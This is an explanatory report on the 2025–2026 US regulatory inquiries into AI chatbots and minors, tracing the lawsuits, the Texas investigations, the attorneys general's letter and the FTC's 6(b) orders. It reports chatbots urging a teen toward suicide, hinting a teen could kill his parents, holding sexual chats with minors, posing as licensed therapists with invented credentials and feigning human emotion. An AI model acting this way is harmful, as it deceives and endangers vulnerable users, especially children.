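# Federal and state inquiries into AI chatbots and child safety after the Social Media Victims Law Center lawsuits

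## The lawsuits and news reports that came before the inquiries, 2024 to August 2025

In August and September 2025, US regulators opened three inquiries into AI chatbots and the minors who use them. The Texas attorney general began investigating Character.AI, a chatbot app, and Meta AI Studio, a tool for building chatbots on Meta's platforms. Forty-four attorneys general then sent a joint warning letter to AI companies. In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to report on their companion chatbots, which can simulate human-like conversation and a personal relationship with the user. The FTC's definition also includes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The agency calls minors under 13 children and those aged 13 to 17 teens.

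The inquiries followed ten months of lawsuits and press reports about minors and chatbots.

### The first suits against Character.AI

The Social Media Victims Law Center (2024) opened in 2021 and says its purpose is to hold social media companies legally accountable. When it turned to chatbots in 2024, its lawyers relied on product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by their defective products. Under strict product liability, the injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

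Megan Garcia, a mother in Orlando, Florida, filed the Center's first chatbot case on October 22, 2024, with the Tech Justice Law Project as co-counsel. She sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men that August as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. It was the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company, according to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*.

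Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out her account of the preceding ten months in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell installed the app in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*. The conversations became romantic and sexual, and he wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. He quit the basketball team and kept to his room. A therapist who did not know about the app attributed his troubles to social media. In his last messages, he asked the character what it would think if he came home right then. It urged him to, and he took his own life moments later.

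*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) argued that the app's design was unsafe for minors, that a much safer design would have cost little or nothing more, and that the company had given families no adequate warning. The complaint also stressed that Character.AI is not a social media product and does not run on content from third parties. This matters because Section 230, a federal law of 1996, protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. On Garcia's theory, the chatbot's words are the company's own output, so Section 230 does not apply. The complaint also included a claim under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, the kind of law that attorneys general also enforce.

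The defendants replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and that the app was not a product. On May 21, 2025 the judge dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest of the case proceed, as Law360 reported in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the central holding was that Character.AI is a product where a claim rests on defects in the app rather than on the ideas or expressions in it. Tech Justice Law reads the ruling as a finding that chatbot output is not speech. Garcia has been more careful, telling senators that the court had rejected the speech argument "so far". A judge at this stage takes the plaintiff's facts as true, so the ruling established that such a suit could proceed but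 did not decide whether Garcia could prove her case.

She never had to, because in January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 on October 12, 2026, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 is the bankruptcy procedure in which a company restructures or sells its assets under a court's supervision.

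On December 9, 2024, two Texas families represented by Garcia's lawyers filed *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024) on behalf of J.F., 17, and B.R., 11. J.F., who has autism, downloaded Character.AI at 15. His parents had set his phone to block apps with an age rating above 12, but Apple's store rated Character.AI at 12, and they never received a request for permission. By their account, he lost 20 pounds within months, stopped wanting to leave the house, and attacked his mother when she took his phone. She found a chat on it in which a character told him it had harmed itself, and another in which he said he would show his parents his own injuries and the chatbot talked him out of it. In one message, a chatbot suggested that killing his parents might be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

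The families used the same product-liability theory as Garcia and asked the court to take the app offline until the company fixed its defects. They added a claim under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the federal law on collecting personal data online from children under 13. The companies agreed to settle this case and others in January 2026.

Before that, Character.AI had forced the dispute into arbitration, a private process outside the courts, according to J.F.'s mother, who testified anonymously at the hearing that the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). The company relied on a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. Regulators have not accepted these terms, so an attorney general can sue in open court.

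### The reports on Meta and the Raine suit

Neither of these suits concerned Meta, whose chatbot is built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. On April 26, 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz, who found that Meta's chatbots held sexual conversations with users, including minors, sometimes in the voices of celebrities such as Kristen Bell and John Cena. The next month, 28 attorneys general wrote to Meta about sexually explicit content reaching minors through its AI assistant, according to Quartz.

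Horwitz, by then at Reuters, followed on August 14 with a report on an internal Meta document that set out what its chatbots were permitted to say. The examples included "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and descriptions of a child's attractiveness. Meta replied that the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them. A written rule is harder to explain as a failure of safeguards than the conduct described in the April report, because someone at the company had to draft it. Such a document is also much more useful than a set of bad transcripts to a regulator who wants to show that a company knew what its product was doing.

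On August 26, Matthew and Maria Raine of Orange County, California, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April at 16. His father told the Senate Judiciary Committee that ChatGPT began as a homework helper and became a confidant, then a "suicide coach". He said ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in six months, six times as often as Adam did, and discouraged Adam from leaving a sign his family might have noticed. OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to direct people to professional help and acknowledged that its systems had not always behaved as intended in sensitive situations, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

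The law firm Edelson brought the Raine suit with the Tech Justice Law Project, not the Social Media Victims Law Center. The suit is easy to credit to the Center because its allegations resemble Garcia's, and the Tech Justice Law Project's involvement probably adds to the confusion. The suit also widened the subject from the invented personalities that Character.AI sells to ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use for ordinary tasks. A parent who had never heard of companion chatbots might well have thought of ChatGPT as a study tool, as the Raines did.

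### What the regulators cited

One way to judge how far the Center's suits caused the inquiries is to look at what the regulators themselves cited.

The attorneys general sent their letter on August 25, eleven days after the Reuters report and one day before the Raines sued, so the Raine suit could not have prompted it. According to Quartz, they began with the "recent revelations" about Meta's rules, which they described as an opportunity to state their concerns. They then turned to other companies and mentioned two lawsuits without naming them, one about a chatbot hinting that a teen should kill his parents and one about a teen's suicide. These match the Texas and Garcia cases, both brought by the Center. As a further motive, the attorneys general cited a lesson learned from social media, which they wrote had harmed children partly because government watchdogs had been too slow (404 Media,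 2025).

The attorneys general were also concerned before the suits. In September 2023, 54 of them signed a letter calling for action to protect children from AI. The letter influenced the Center's lawyers, who quoted it on the first page of both complaints.

The FTC cited even less. Its *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process*, dated September 10, 2025, refers only to "media reports" that some companies had released AI companions without properly checking for harm to children, and names no lawsuit or company. Meador (2025), one of the three commissioners, gave more detail in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*. He opened with Adam Raine's death and cited the Raines' complaint directly. Garcia's case appears in a footnote, as a *New York Times* article, beside a report about a different chatbot. Meador then went through the *Journal*'s and Reuters' findings on Meta.

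On this evidence, the Center's suits contributed to the inquiries, but neither the attorneys general nor the FTC put them first. The suits supplied two of the attorneys general's examples and one footnote in one FTC commissioner's statement. The Center filed three more suits against Character.AI in mid-September, after the FTC had acted, so those cannot have prompted the FTC's action.

Counting citations probably understates the Center's role, though. Press coverage and litigation are hard to separate here: *The New York Times* broke the news of Garcia's suit, as Miller and Lennett noted in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (2024), and some of the FTC's unnamed "media reports" may be coverage of the Center's cases. Meador also wrote that chatbots "are products like any other", which is close to what Garcia's lawyers had persuaded a federal judge to accept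 in May, although the statement does not mention that ruling. Because officials choose which reasons to publish, none of these documents can establish whether the regulators would have acted in the same weeks without the suits.

### The law and the instruments

Regulators' power over chatbot makers rests mostly on the ban on unfair or deceptive practices in the FTC Act and, in varying words, in state consumer protection laws. Under the federal standard, a practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Presenting an app as fit for 12-year-olds could be deceptive if its characters engage in sexual role-play, and releasing it without working safeguards could be unfair.

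COPPA is more precise and covers fewer people. A service aimed at children under 13, or one that knows a user is under 13, must tell parents what data it collects and get their verifiable consent before collecting it. Amended rules that took effect on June 23, 2025 also require separate consent before a company shares a child's data with third parties, PPC Land reported. Of the four minors in these cases, only B.R. was young enough for COPPA to apply, because Sewell Setzer, J.F. and Adam Raine were all 13 or older when they used the chatbots.

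Regulators have three ways to press a company on these laws, and in 2025 they used all of them. The weakest is a warning letter, which doesn't require the company to do anything, even reply. But a letter makes it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know, which may be why the attorneys general ended theirs by warning companies that "knowingly" harm kids.

A 6(b) order, named after a section of the FTC Act, legally requires a company to answer the FTC's questions in a sworn report. The FTC issues these orders to conduct studies, and receiving one is not an accusation. Meador said the chatbot study had no specific law enforcement purpose and left any enforcement to later, targeted inquiries if the facts called for them.

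An investigation puts a company at the most risk because the regulator is trying to determine whether that company broke the law. The regulator's main tool is the civil investigative demand, a subpoena-like demand for documents or answers issued before any lawsuit. The investigation may end in a lawsuit, a settlement or no action. Texas opened an investigation of this kind in August 2025.

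## The Texas investigation and the letter from 44 attorneys general, August 2025

Texas was already investigating Character.AI when it opened its chatbot inquiry in August 2025. Attorney General Ken Paxton had announced the earlier investigation on December 12, 2024, three days after two Texas families filed *A.F. v. Character Technologies*. It covered Character.AI and 14 other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord. Futurism and The Record's *Texas AG launches investigation into 15 tech companies* both linked the announcement to the families' allegations, but Paxton's office described it as a follow-up to its lawsuit against TikTok. The office had probably planned the investigation before the families sued, since three days is little time to select 15 companies. The families' case may still explain why the list included a chatbot company when most of the others were social media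 platforms.

### The two Texas laws behind the 2024 investigation

The first law is the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act. According to the Texas Attorney General's Office, it forbids online services to share, disclose or sell a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission, and requires them to give parents tools to manage the privacy settings on a child's account. It protects everyone under 18, including the teens COPPA leaves out. The act also requires platforms to filter harmful content out of what minors see, according to MediaPost's *Texas Investigates Instagram, Reddit, Others Over Children's Privacy*. A federal judge had temporarily blocked that requirement in August 2024, which may be why Paxton's office left it out of its summary.

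The second is the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, which requires companies to give notice and get consent before they use certain personal data. Companies may collect only what they reasonably need for their disclosed purposes, a rule quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*. This act protects teens less, because its special protection for children's data stops at 13. Texas must give a company 30 days to fix a violation before suing.

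Paxton's office said both laws cover how minors interact with AI products. That is debatable for the SCOPE Act, which applies to services where users can socialize with each other, create profiles and post content that others can see. Character.AI arguably qualifies because its users publish the characters they make. It is harder to argue that the act covers a chatbot that talks with one person at a time.

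Neither law does much about the harm that the Texas families described. A company could handle a teen's data lawfully and give parents every required setting while its chatbot encouraged the teen to injure himself. Texas needed a different law to address what chatbots tell their users.

### Chatbots posing as therapists

Paxton announced the second investigation on August 18, 2025, under the state's consumer protection laws. *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025) alleges that chatbots on platforms "including Meta AI Studio and Character.AI" impersonated licensed mental health professionals, invented qualifications and offered private counseling. It also alleges that the chatbots promised confidentiality while the terms of service let the companies log conversations and use them for targeted advertising and algorithm development. Paxton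 had already issued civil investigative demands to the companies.

The announcement came four days after Reuters reported on Meta's internal chatbot rules, but Paxton's office did not mention those rules or romantic conversations with children. Its theory is much closer to earlier complaints about fake therapists. In April 2025, 404 Media reported that chatbots built by users with Meta AI Studio made up license numbers when asked for their credentials. In June, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups sent the FTC and state attorneys general a complaint about therapist characters on the same two platforms. Paxton's office cited neither the report nor the complaint, but its choice of Meta AI Studio, a fairly obscure product, suggests that someone there had read at least one of them.

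### What Texas would have to prove

The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act prohibits false, misleading or deceptive acts in trade or commerce. Unlike the FTC Act, it gives the attorney general no broad power over unfair practices. Evidence that a chatbot hurt a child would therefore not be enough without evidence of deception. This probably helps explain why Paxton focused on false credentials.

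Texas would begin by showing that the companies offered their chatbots in trade or commerce. This is usually easy, but the companies could contest it because the act defines a service as something people buy or lease, and anyone can use both products for free. Texas could answer that Character.AI also sells subscriptions and that Meta makes its money by showing advertisements to users of its free services.

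The state would then have to identify a false or misleading statement. The act's examples include claiming that a service has an approval or characteristic it lacks. A chatbot that calls itself a licensed psychologist fits that description well. The case is less clear for a character merely named "Psychologist", because a company can say the character is fictional, like a doctor in a television drama.

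Texas would also have to show that the company is responsible for the statement, which may be the hardest step. Users create most of the characters on both platforms, so the companies could invoke Section 230. But a user who names a character "Psychologist" doesn't write its replies. If the company's model produced the sentence about a license, Texas could use Garcia's theory that the words are the company's own. Texas would have a weaker case if the character's creator wrote the false credential into its public description.

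Finally, the statement must be capable of deceiving an ordinary person. In *Spradling v. Williams* (1978), the Texas Supreme Court accepted a definition that protects people even if they are ignorant, unthinking or credulous, which helps the state because its case is about children.

A private plaintiff would have to prove that a child believed the chatbot and was harmed as a result, but Texas would not have to prove either. For most kinds of false statement, Texas also would not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Intent matters if Texas accuses a company of withholding information to win customers, which is one way to plead the privacy complaint.

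### Whether a disclaimer answers the charge

Both companies responded in TechCrunch's *Texas attorney general accuses Meta, Character.AI of misleading kids*. Meta said that it labels its AIs clearly, tells users that responses come from AI, not people, and designs its models to direct users to qualified professionals when appropriate. Character.AI said that it reminds users in every chat to treat what the character says as fiction, and also warns them not to rely on characters with names such as "therapist" or "doctor" for professional advice. Both said their services are not meant for children under 13.

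These disclaimers are a defense to part of the charge. An adult who reads "this is not a real person" above a chat with a therapist character will have trouble claiming later to have believed a human clinician was typing. The warnings on therapist characters are a stronger defense because they address the mistake Texas is worried about.

Character.AI's chatbots can contradict its disclaimers. A user who reads the warning, doubts a therapist character and asks whether it is really licensed may get a confident yes, with a license number. That answer comes after the disclaimer and responds to the user's own question, so it is likely to count for more, especially with a lonely 14-year-old. In consumer law, a general warning does not usually cure a specific false claim, because courts look at the overall impression. The extra warnings on therapist characters also show that Character.AI knew people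 were making these characters and left them up. If the company can detect the word "therapist" to attach a warning, it could presumably stop the character from claiming a license.

The age limits help the companies less, because both services admitted teens in August 2025. A rule against younger children does not answer a claim that a chatbot deceived a 15-year-old. Telling users that they are talking to a machine also does not show them whether a promise of confidentiality is true, since software may or may not keep conversations private.

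The companies had a stronger factual defense on privacy. Character.AI told TechCrunch that it was only beginning to explore targeted advertising and had not used the content of chats for it. If that is true, Paxton's office overstated its case against Character.AI by treating what the terms allowed as something the company had done. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using people's conversations with its AI to personalize ads that December, so any promise of confidentiality a Meta chatbot has made since then has been false.

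### The investigation up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, Texas had not announced a lawsuit against Character.AI, a settlement with it, or an end to either investigation. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described Kentucky's January 2026 suit against the company as the first chatbot harm case from any state, so Texas had not sued by then. Since the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October, Texas has had less to gain from pursuing it.

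The companies' answers to the civil investigative demands are not public either. Texas law generally keeps documents obtained this way confidential, so the lack of public documents is weak evidence of how much the state has learned.

On August 26, 2026, Paxton announced that Meta would pay Texas more than $1 billion to settle claims over social media, as Klibanoff reported in *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion in child safety case* (2026). The company agreed to stricter age assurance, meaning checks or estimates of users' ages, and to a daily two-hour limit for teens. It will also turn off notifications during school hours and hide likes by default, according to KTRH's *Paxton Secures Over $1 Billion from Meta in Historic Settlement* (2026). Better age checks could affect Meta's chatbots, which run inside the same apps, but the announced terms are about feeds and notifications.

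ComplexDiscovery found no published text of the agreement by August 29 and could not establish whether Texas released Meta from any claims in return. A broad release could have ended the chatbot investigation of Meta without an announcement. The settlement could cover chatbots even though Texas had not sued Meta over them, because Texas had never sued Meta in the social media matter either.

Texas filed its first big chatbot case on October 23, 2026, when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Collin County. Paxton had not named OpenAI in August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) describes a petition with one count under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and another under the SCOPE Act. Texas alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and reliability, and that the chatbot falsely presents itself as having human emotions to win users' trust. The claim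 about emotions is broader than the therapist theory because it can apply to a chatbot that fakes sympathy without mentioning a license.

Texas is seeking $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state has also asked the court to require OpenAI to block minors from ChatGPT and to get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for new models. These demands go far beyond better disclaimers, and no court has ruled on them.

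Paxton was running for the US Senate throughout this period. He sued Discord, one of the 15 companies from the 2024 investigation, four days before his Republican runoff in May 2026, amid what The Texas Tribune (2026) called a flurry of such suits. Klibanoff also noted that Elon Musk, whose company makes the rival chatbot Grok, was funding Paxton's campaign, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. These facts are a fair reason to question Paxton's choice of targets, but they do not make the claims against OpenAI wrong. His candidacy is a poor explanation for the silence on Character.AI, since a candidate already suing technology companies would have gained from another suit.

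Paxton ran for the Senate instead of seeking another term as attorney general, so a successor will take over the OpenAI case and the Character.AI investigation in January 2027, whoever wins the Senate race. The OpenAI case has a court file and outside lawyers to keep it going, but neither is publicly known to exist for the Character.AI investigation, and the new attorney general could drop it without explanation.

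### The letter of August 25, 2025

A week after Paxton's announcement, 44 attorneys general sent a letter about chatbots' sexual conversations with children, which Texas had left out. Republicans Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Alan Wilson of South Carolina led the effort with Democrats Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina. The attorneys general accused Meta of approving AI assistants that could flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children as young as eight, and said this conduct appeared to break their states' criminal laws.

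The letter went to large developers such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and to makers of companion apps. Reports disagree on the number of recipients, partly because the attorneys general listed the app Replika separately from Luka, the company that makes it.

The attorneys general told every recipient that conduct which would be unlawful for a person is not excusable because a machine does it. This is a persuasive reply to a company that blames its software, because the company built the chatbot, released it and profits from it. The argument is weaker as a statement of criminal law. Whether an adult is guilty of sexually soliciting a child depends partly on what that adult knows and intends, and a chatbot has no intent that a court would recognize. Prosecutors would have to prove that a person at the company had the required knowledge and intent. Meta's internal rules could help with that,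 but a rule about what a chatbot may say does not by itself show an intent to solicit a particular child. Consumer protection law is an easier route, since a state can often win without proving intent.

The attorneys general also argued that companies which benefit from children's engagement have a legal obligation to them as consumers. If this means that a company may not deceive a child any more than an adult, it is ordinary consumer law. A reading that requires companies to design their chatbots around children's welfare is much more ambitious. Laws against deception do not generally create such a duty, and state laws on unfair practices differ, so the 44 signatures do not establish a single legal standard. That broader reading is closer to the product liability theory in Garcia's case, which relies on a different body of law.

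The attorneys general wrote an angry letter but made few requests that anyone could check. They told the companies not to hurt children and to put children's well-being first when deciding how products should treat them. They set no technical standard for age assurance or romantic role-play, so a company could agree with the whole letter without changing its products. Each signatory would need to issue a demand under its own state's law to obtain internal documents or chat records.

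The recipients published no joint reply. On August 29, four days after the letter, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teens, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also limited teens' access to some of its AI characters. OpenAI announced parental controls in early September. The letter may have led both companies to act sooner, but Meta was also facing the reaction to the Reuters report, and the Raines had just sued OpenAI.

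## The FTC's orders to seven companies, September 2025 to December 2026

On September 11, 2025, seventeen days after the attorneys general's letter, the FTC announced 6(b) orders. Companies must answer these orders under oath, whereas the attorneys general could not make any company answer their letter. According to the FTC, the commissioners voted 3-0 to send the orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The law firm Hunton's *FTC to Study AI Chatbot Risks to Children* recounted that early press reports had mentioned the nine largest chatbot providers.

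Instagram belongs to Meta, so the seven orders went to six corporate groups. The FTC probably listed Instagram separately because the *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) does not require a company to collect information from separately incorporated subsidiaries. An order to Meta alone might therefore have missed records that only Instagram holds.

Each company had 45 days from receiving the order to report on the period since January 1, 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so OpenAI's answers should include testing it did before the release. The FTC set no start date for a few subjects, such as age limits and research on harm. The deadline had some flexibility because the agency also invited companies to negotiate narrower requests with its staff.

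### What the commissioners wanted to learn

In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) began with the administration's policy of keeping the United States dominant in AI and promised to give the technology room to develop. She was concerned by reports that chatbots had had alarming chats with young users and that employees had warned their companies about weak protections. She mostly wanted basic facts, such as which age groups use companion chatbots and for how long, partly so that lawmakers would have them. According to her footnotes, her calls for a study go back to a speech on April 22, 2025, four days before *The Wall Street Journal* published its investigation of Meta's chatbots, so at least one commissioner was apparently interested before the worst press about Meta.

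Meador wanted to know why the models behave as they do, and quoted the White House's AI plan, which says that even their developers understand them poorly. He was also more willing to go to court, writing that the FTC "should not hesitate to act" if companies had broken the law.

The order's definition of a companion product is broad enough for either purpose. It includes any program that uses generative AI and "can simulate human-like communication", for example by offering emotional support, educational or professional advice, or entertainment. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini plainly qualify. The FTC's resolution a day earlier had also described companions as simulating interpersonal relationships. The order's definition omits relationships, so OpenAI and Google cannot argue that they sell assistants rather than companions.

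The drawback of this breadth is that usage figures for ChatGPT will mix teens who confide in it with teens who want their algebra checked. The FTC can separate the two groups only as far as the companies do, which may be why it also asked how they measure and categorize users' behavior.

### The 23 specifications

The order contains 23 numbered requests, called specifications. The first six cover the company's owners, finances, websites and staff, including how many people work on safety. The seventh covers the products and how they make money. Companies had to state each product's monthly revenue by age group and explain any connection they had drawn between revenue and engagement. They also had to hand over plans for making chats longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors. If a company had told investors that longer chats sell more subscriptions, it would have trouble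 claiming that a 14-year-old's five-hour sessions were unintended.

The FTC then asked for monthly figures on users, chat sessions, minutes and the number of characters each person talks to. Companies had to break the figures down into children, teens, all minors, adults aged 18 to 24, and everyone older, plus any narrower age ranges under 25 that they already used. For time spent, the FTC asked for the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile instead of an average.

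A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 100 teens use an app on a given day: 60 for 10 minutes, 30 for half an hour and 10 for five hours. Ranked from lightest to heaviest use, the median is 10 minutes and the 75th percentile is 30 minutes. Both look harmless, but the 95th percentile is 300 minutes, because the ten heaviest users make up the top 10%. Those ten teens account for 3,000 of the group's 4,500 minutes, or two-thirds of all use. The average is 45 minutes, which doesn't match any teen's actual use.

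Even the 95th percentile would miss the heavy users if they made up less than 5% of users. The FTC asked for monthly minutes as well as daily ones, which helps to distinguish habitual use from a single day of heavy use.

The FTC asked each company how it decided whether to allow, forbid or change the prevalence of sexually themed conversations, including those with minors, and how common these conversations were in each age group. Reuters had shown what Meta's rules permitted. The companies' answers could show how often chatbots actually had such conversations and whether policy changes made any difference.

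The agency also asked what the companies claim about characters presented as licensed professionals, the subject of the Texas investigation. The same specification covers what the companies told app stores about suitable ages. That could matter to families like J.F.'s, which relied on an app store's age rating.

Several specifications cover testing before and after release. For each version of a product, a company had to report which harms it checked for, what results it considered good enough, and the job title of whoever approved the release. It also had to list the safeguards it considered or tested and explain any rejections.

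Those reasons may be the most useful evidence in the study, because the test for an unfair practice weighs injury against benefits. Suppose a company tested a limit on late-night use, found that it reduced distress among teens, and dropped it because they used the app less. The FTC would then have the company's own account of both the injury and the benefits. It would have much less evidence from a company that never considered the limit.

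The FTC also made it difficult for companies to omit a problem by refusing to call it harmful. It defined a "negative impact" as any actual or potential adverse effect, including from excessive use, and required information on the ten most common complaint topics that a company had not classified as negative impacts.

Companies had to describe the age-assurance methods they use, those they rejected, and what happens when a user's messages suggest that the user is a child. The answers could matter under COPPA, because a company might struggle to deny knowing that a user was under 13 if its own systems had flagged a message about being in fourth grade.

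The FTC asked for monthly complaint counts and the complaints themselves, with identities removed. It also demanded documents about concerns employees had raised, which could confirm or undercut the reports that troubled Holyoak. Other requests covered internal research and parental controls, including whether each control is on by default and how many users have turned it on.

Companies also had to explain what personal information they keep from chats, what they infer from it, who receives it and how long they keep it after a request to delete it. A teen may tell a chatbot about an eating disorder that no one else knows about, so an inference drawn from the chat can be as sensitive as a medical record. The last specification required companies to submit any other documents they used to prepare their answers.

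### What outside testers can and cannot see

A test of ChatGPT for Teens shows how much an outsider can learn without such records. OpenAI launched this set of protections for users aged 13 to 17 on August 18, 2026. In October, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated it an "unacceptable risk". The group, which evaluates media and technology for families, had used accounts registered to invented teens to run more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after.

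Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. On a 13-year-old's account, the share of replies to those 201 prompts that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%. But ChatGPT encouraged the teen to involve a trusted adult in 94% of replies, up from 87%, and it refused sexual role-play before and after the launch.

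Common Sense Media also created more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents and used them to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. Testing other accounts over several weeks produced four alerts. In a separate check, testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT acknowledged in conversation that a user was 13 but never switched the account to the teen version.

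OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time, which weakens the finding of no alerts, but others had been linked for longer. The objection hardly affects the hotline figures, which come from ChatGPT's replies. A bigger problem for those figures, which Common Sense Media acknowledges, is that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused the decline. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, which makes its harsh rating harder to dismiss as hostility to the company.

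Unlike tests with invented teens, OpenAI's records could show how many real teens disclose a crisis, how many parents receive an alert, and how long the alert takes. They could also show whether OpenAI considered making alerts more sensitive and, if so, why it decided against it. If its staff compared the same model with and without the teen settings, the results would settle the question that the outside test left open.

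But the FTC may not have those records. Each order runs only until the company has fully complied, and ChatGPT for Teens launched eleven months after the orders went out. If OpenAI had finished its report by then, the report would not cover the new features. Common Sense Media published its findings seven weeks after the launch, faster than the FTC could.

### Gaps in the evidence

The study relies on companies to report on themselves. The oath gives them a strong reason not to lie, but a company that never counted sexual conversations with minors can give whatever information it has and explain why the answer is incomplete. The age data is also weak, because a 12-year-old who registered as 25 will probably be counted as an adult. As a result, the companies with the poorest age checks may report the fewest children.

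The public will see less than the FTC does. The agency can publish confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, and companies are likely to claim confidentiality for the most revealing material. The FTC can name companies when it reports other facts, but a parent might still read that one company rejected a safeguard because of its cost without learning which one.

The FTC also sent no orders to smaller companies that specialize in companion chatbots, including the makers of Replika and Chai. Meador's statement cited a report about Nomi, a companion chatbot that told a user how to kill himself, yet its maker received no order. Ferguson defended the short list in a June 2026 interview with MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, saying that the FTC chose the companies selectively because it "didn't want this thing to last forever". That is a sensible reason to study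 large companies first, but the FTC may therefore learn little about apps whose whole business is simulated friendship or romance.

Senators have pointed to other people the study could miss. Scott and Gillibrand (2026), in *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, described a 76-year-old man who was fatally injured while traveling to meet a chatbot he believed was a real person. The FTC's resolution names the elderly as a vulnerable group, but the order's oldest age group is 25 and over, so its data would not show older people's use separately. In March 2026, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) supported the study but urged the agency to use its full authority against deceptive sellers of AI toys. The order defines users as only those who reach a chatbot through an app or a browser, which appears to exclude small children who talk to AI toys.

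### Whether to study first

The FTC had begun receiving responses by November 10, 2025 (Hughes, 2025, *US FTC gets responses to chatbot survey as it prioritizes kids' privacy*). In the June 2026 interview, Ferguson said that companies were cooperating and that he expected to publish a report "sometime next year", meaning 2027. He added that these studies usually take about five years, so a 2027 report would be quick for the agency. As of early December 2026, the FTC had published no report and announced no new date.

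Ferguson told MLex that he was waiting because deception legally depends on what consumers expect, and he thinks the companies' answers will help the FTC determine those expectations before it judges the companies' claims. He said he did not want "to learn about the market through enforcement". He also hoped the data would help Congress and state legislators, who have been working largely from individual tragedies and press reports.

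There is a reasonable case for this, since a badly chosen lawsuit could set a precedent that protects the companies, and a badly written rule could cut teens off from a useful tutor without helping the few in danger. Ambrose (2026) makes a similar argument about the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced in the states in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. She warns against moral panic and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The FTC's study could help document those harms. Miller and Kowarski (2025) reported in *FTC's Meador sees 'real harm' to kids from AI chatbots* that even Meador, who called the risk to children "particularly acute", opposed regulating the whole industry in advance.

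Delay also has drawbacks. A teen who was 15 when the orders went out will be 16 or 17 when the report appears, and only then might the FTC begin cases that take years. MLex counted at least 20 wrongful death suits by June 2026. At least seven states had already restricted how chatbots deal with minors by then, so the report will come too late to inform those laws. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors in 2025 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*), so part of the report may describe a service that no longer exists in that form.

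Ferguson's argument is strongest for difficult questions, such as whether an emotionally warm chatbot is an unfair product to offer a 14-year-old, and much weaker for plain falsehoods. The FTC did not need a multiyear study of the chatbot industry to act against DoNotPay over its claim to offer the "world's first robot lawyer". A chatbot that invents a therapist's license raises much the same problem. A 6(b) study does not prevent the agency from investigating a particular company at the same time.

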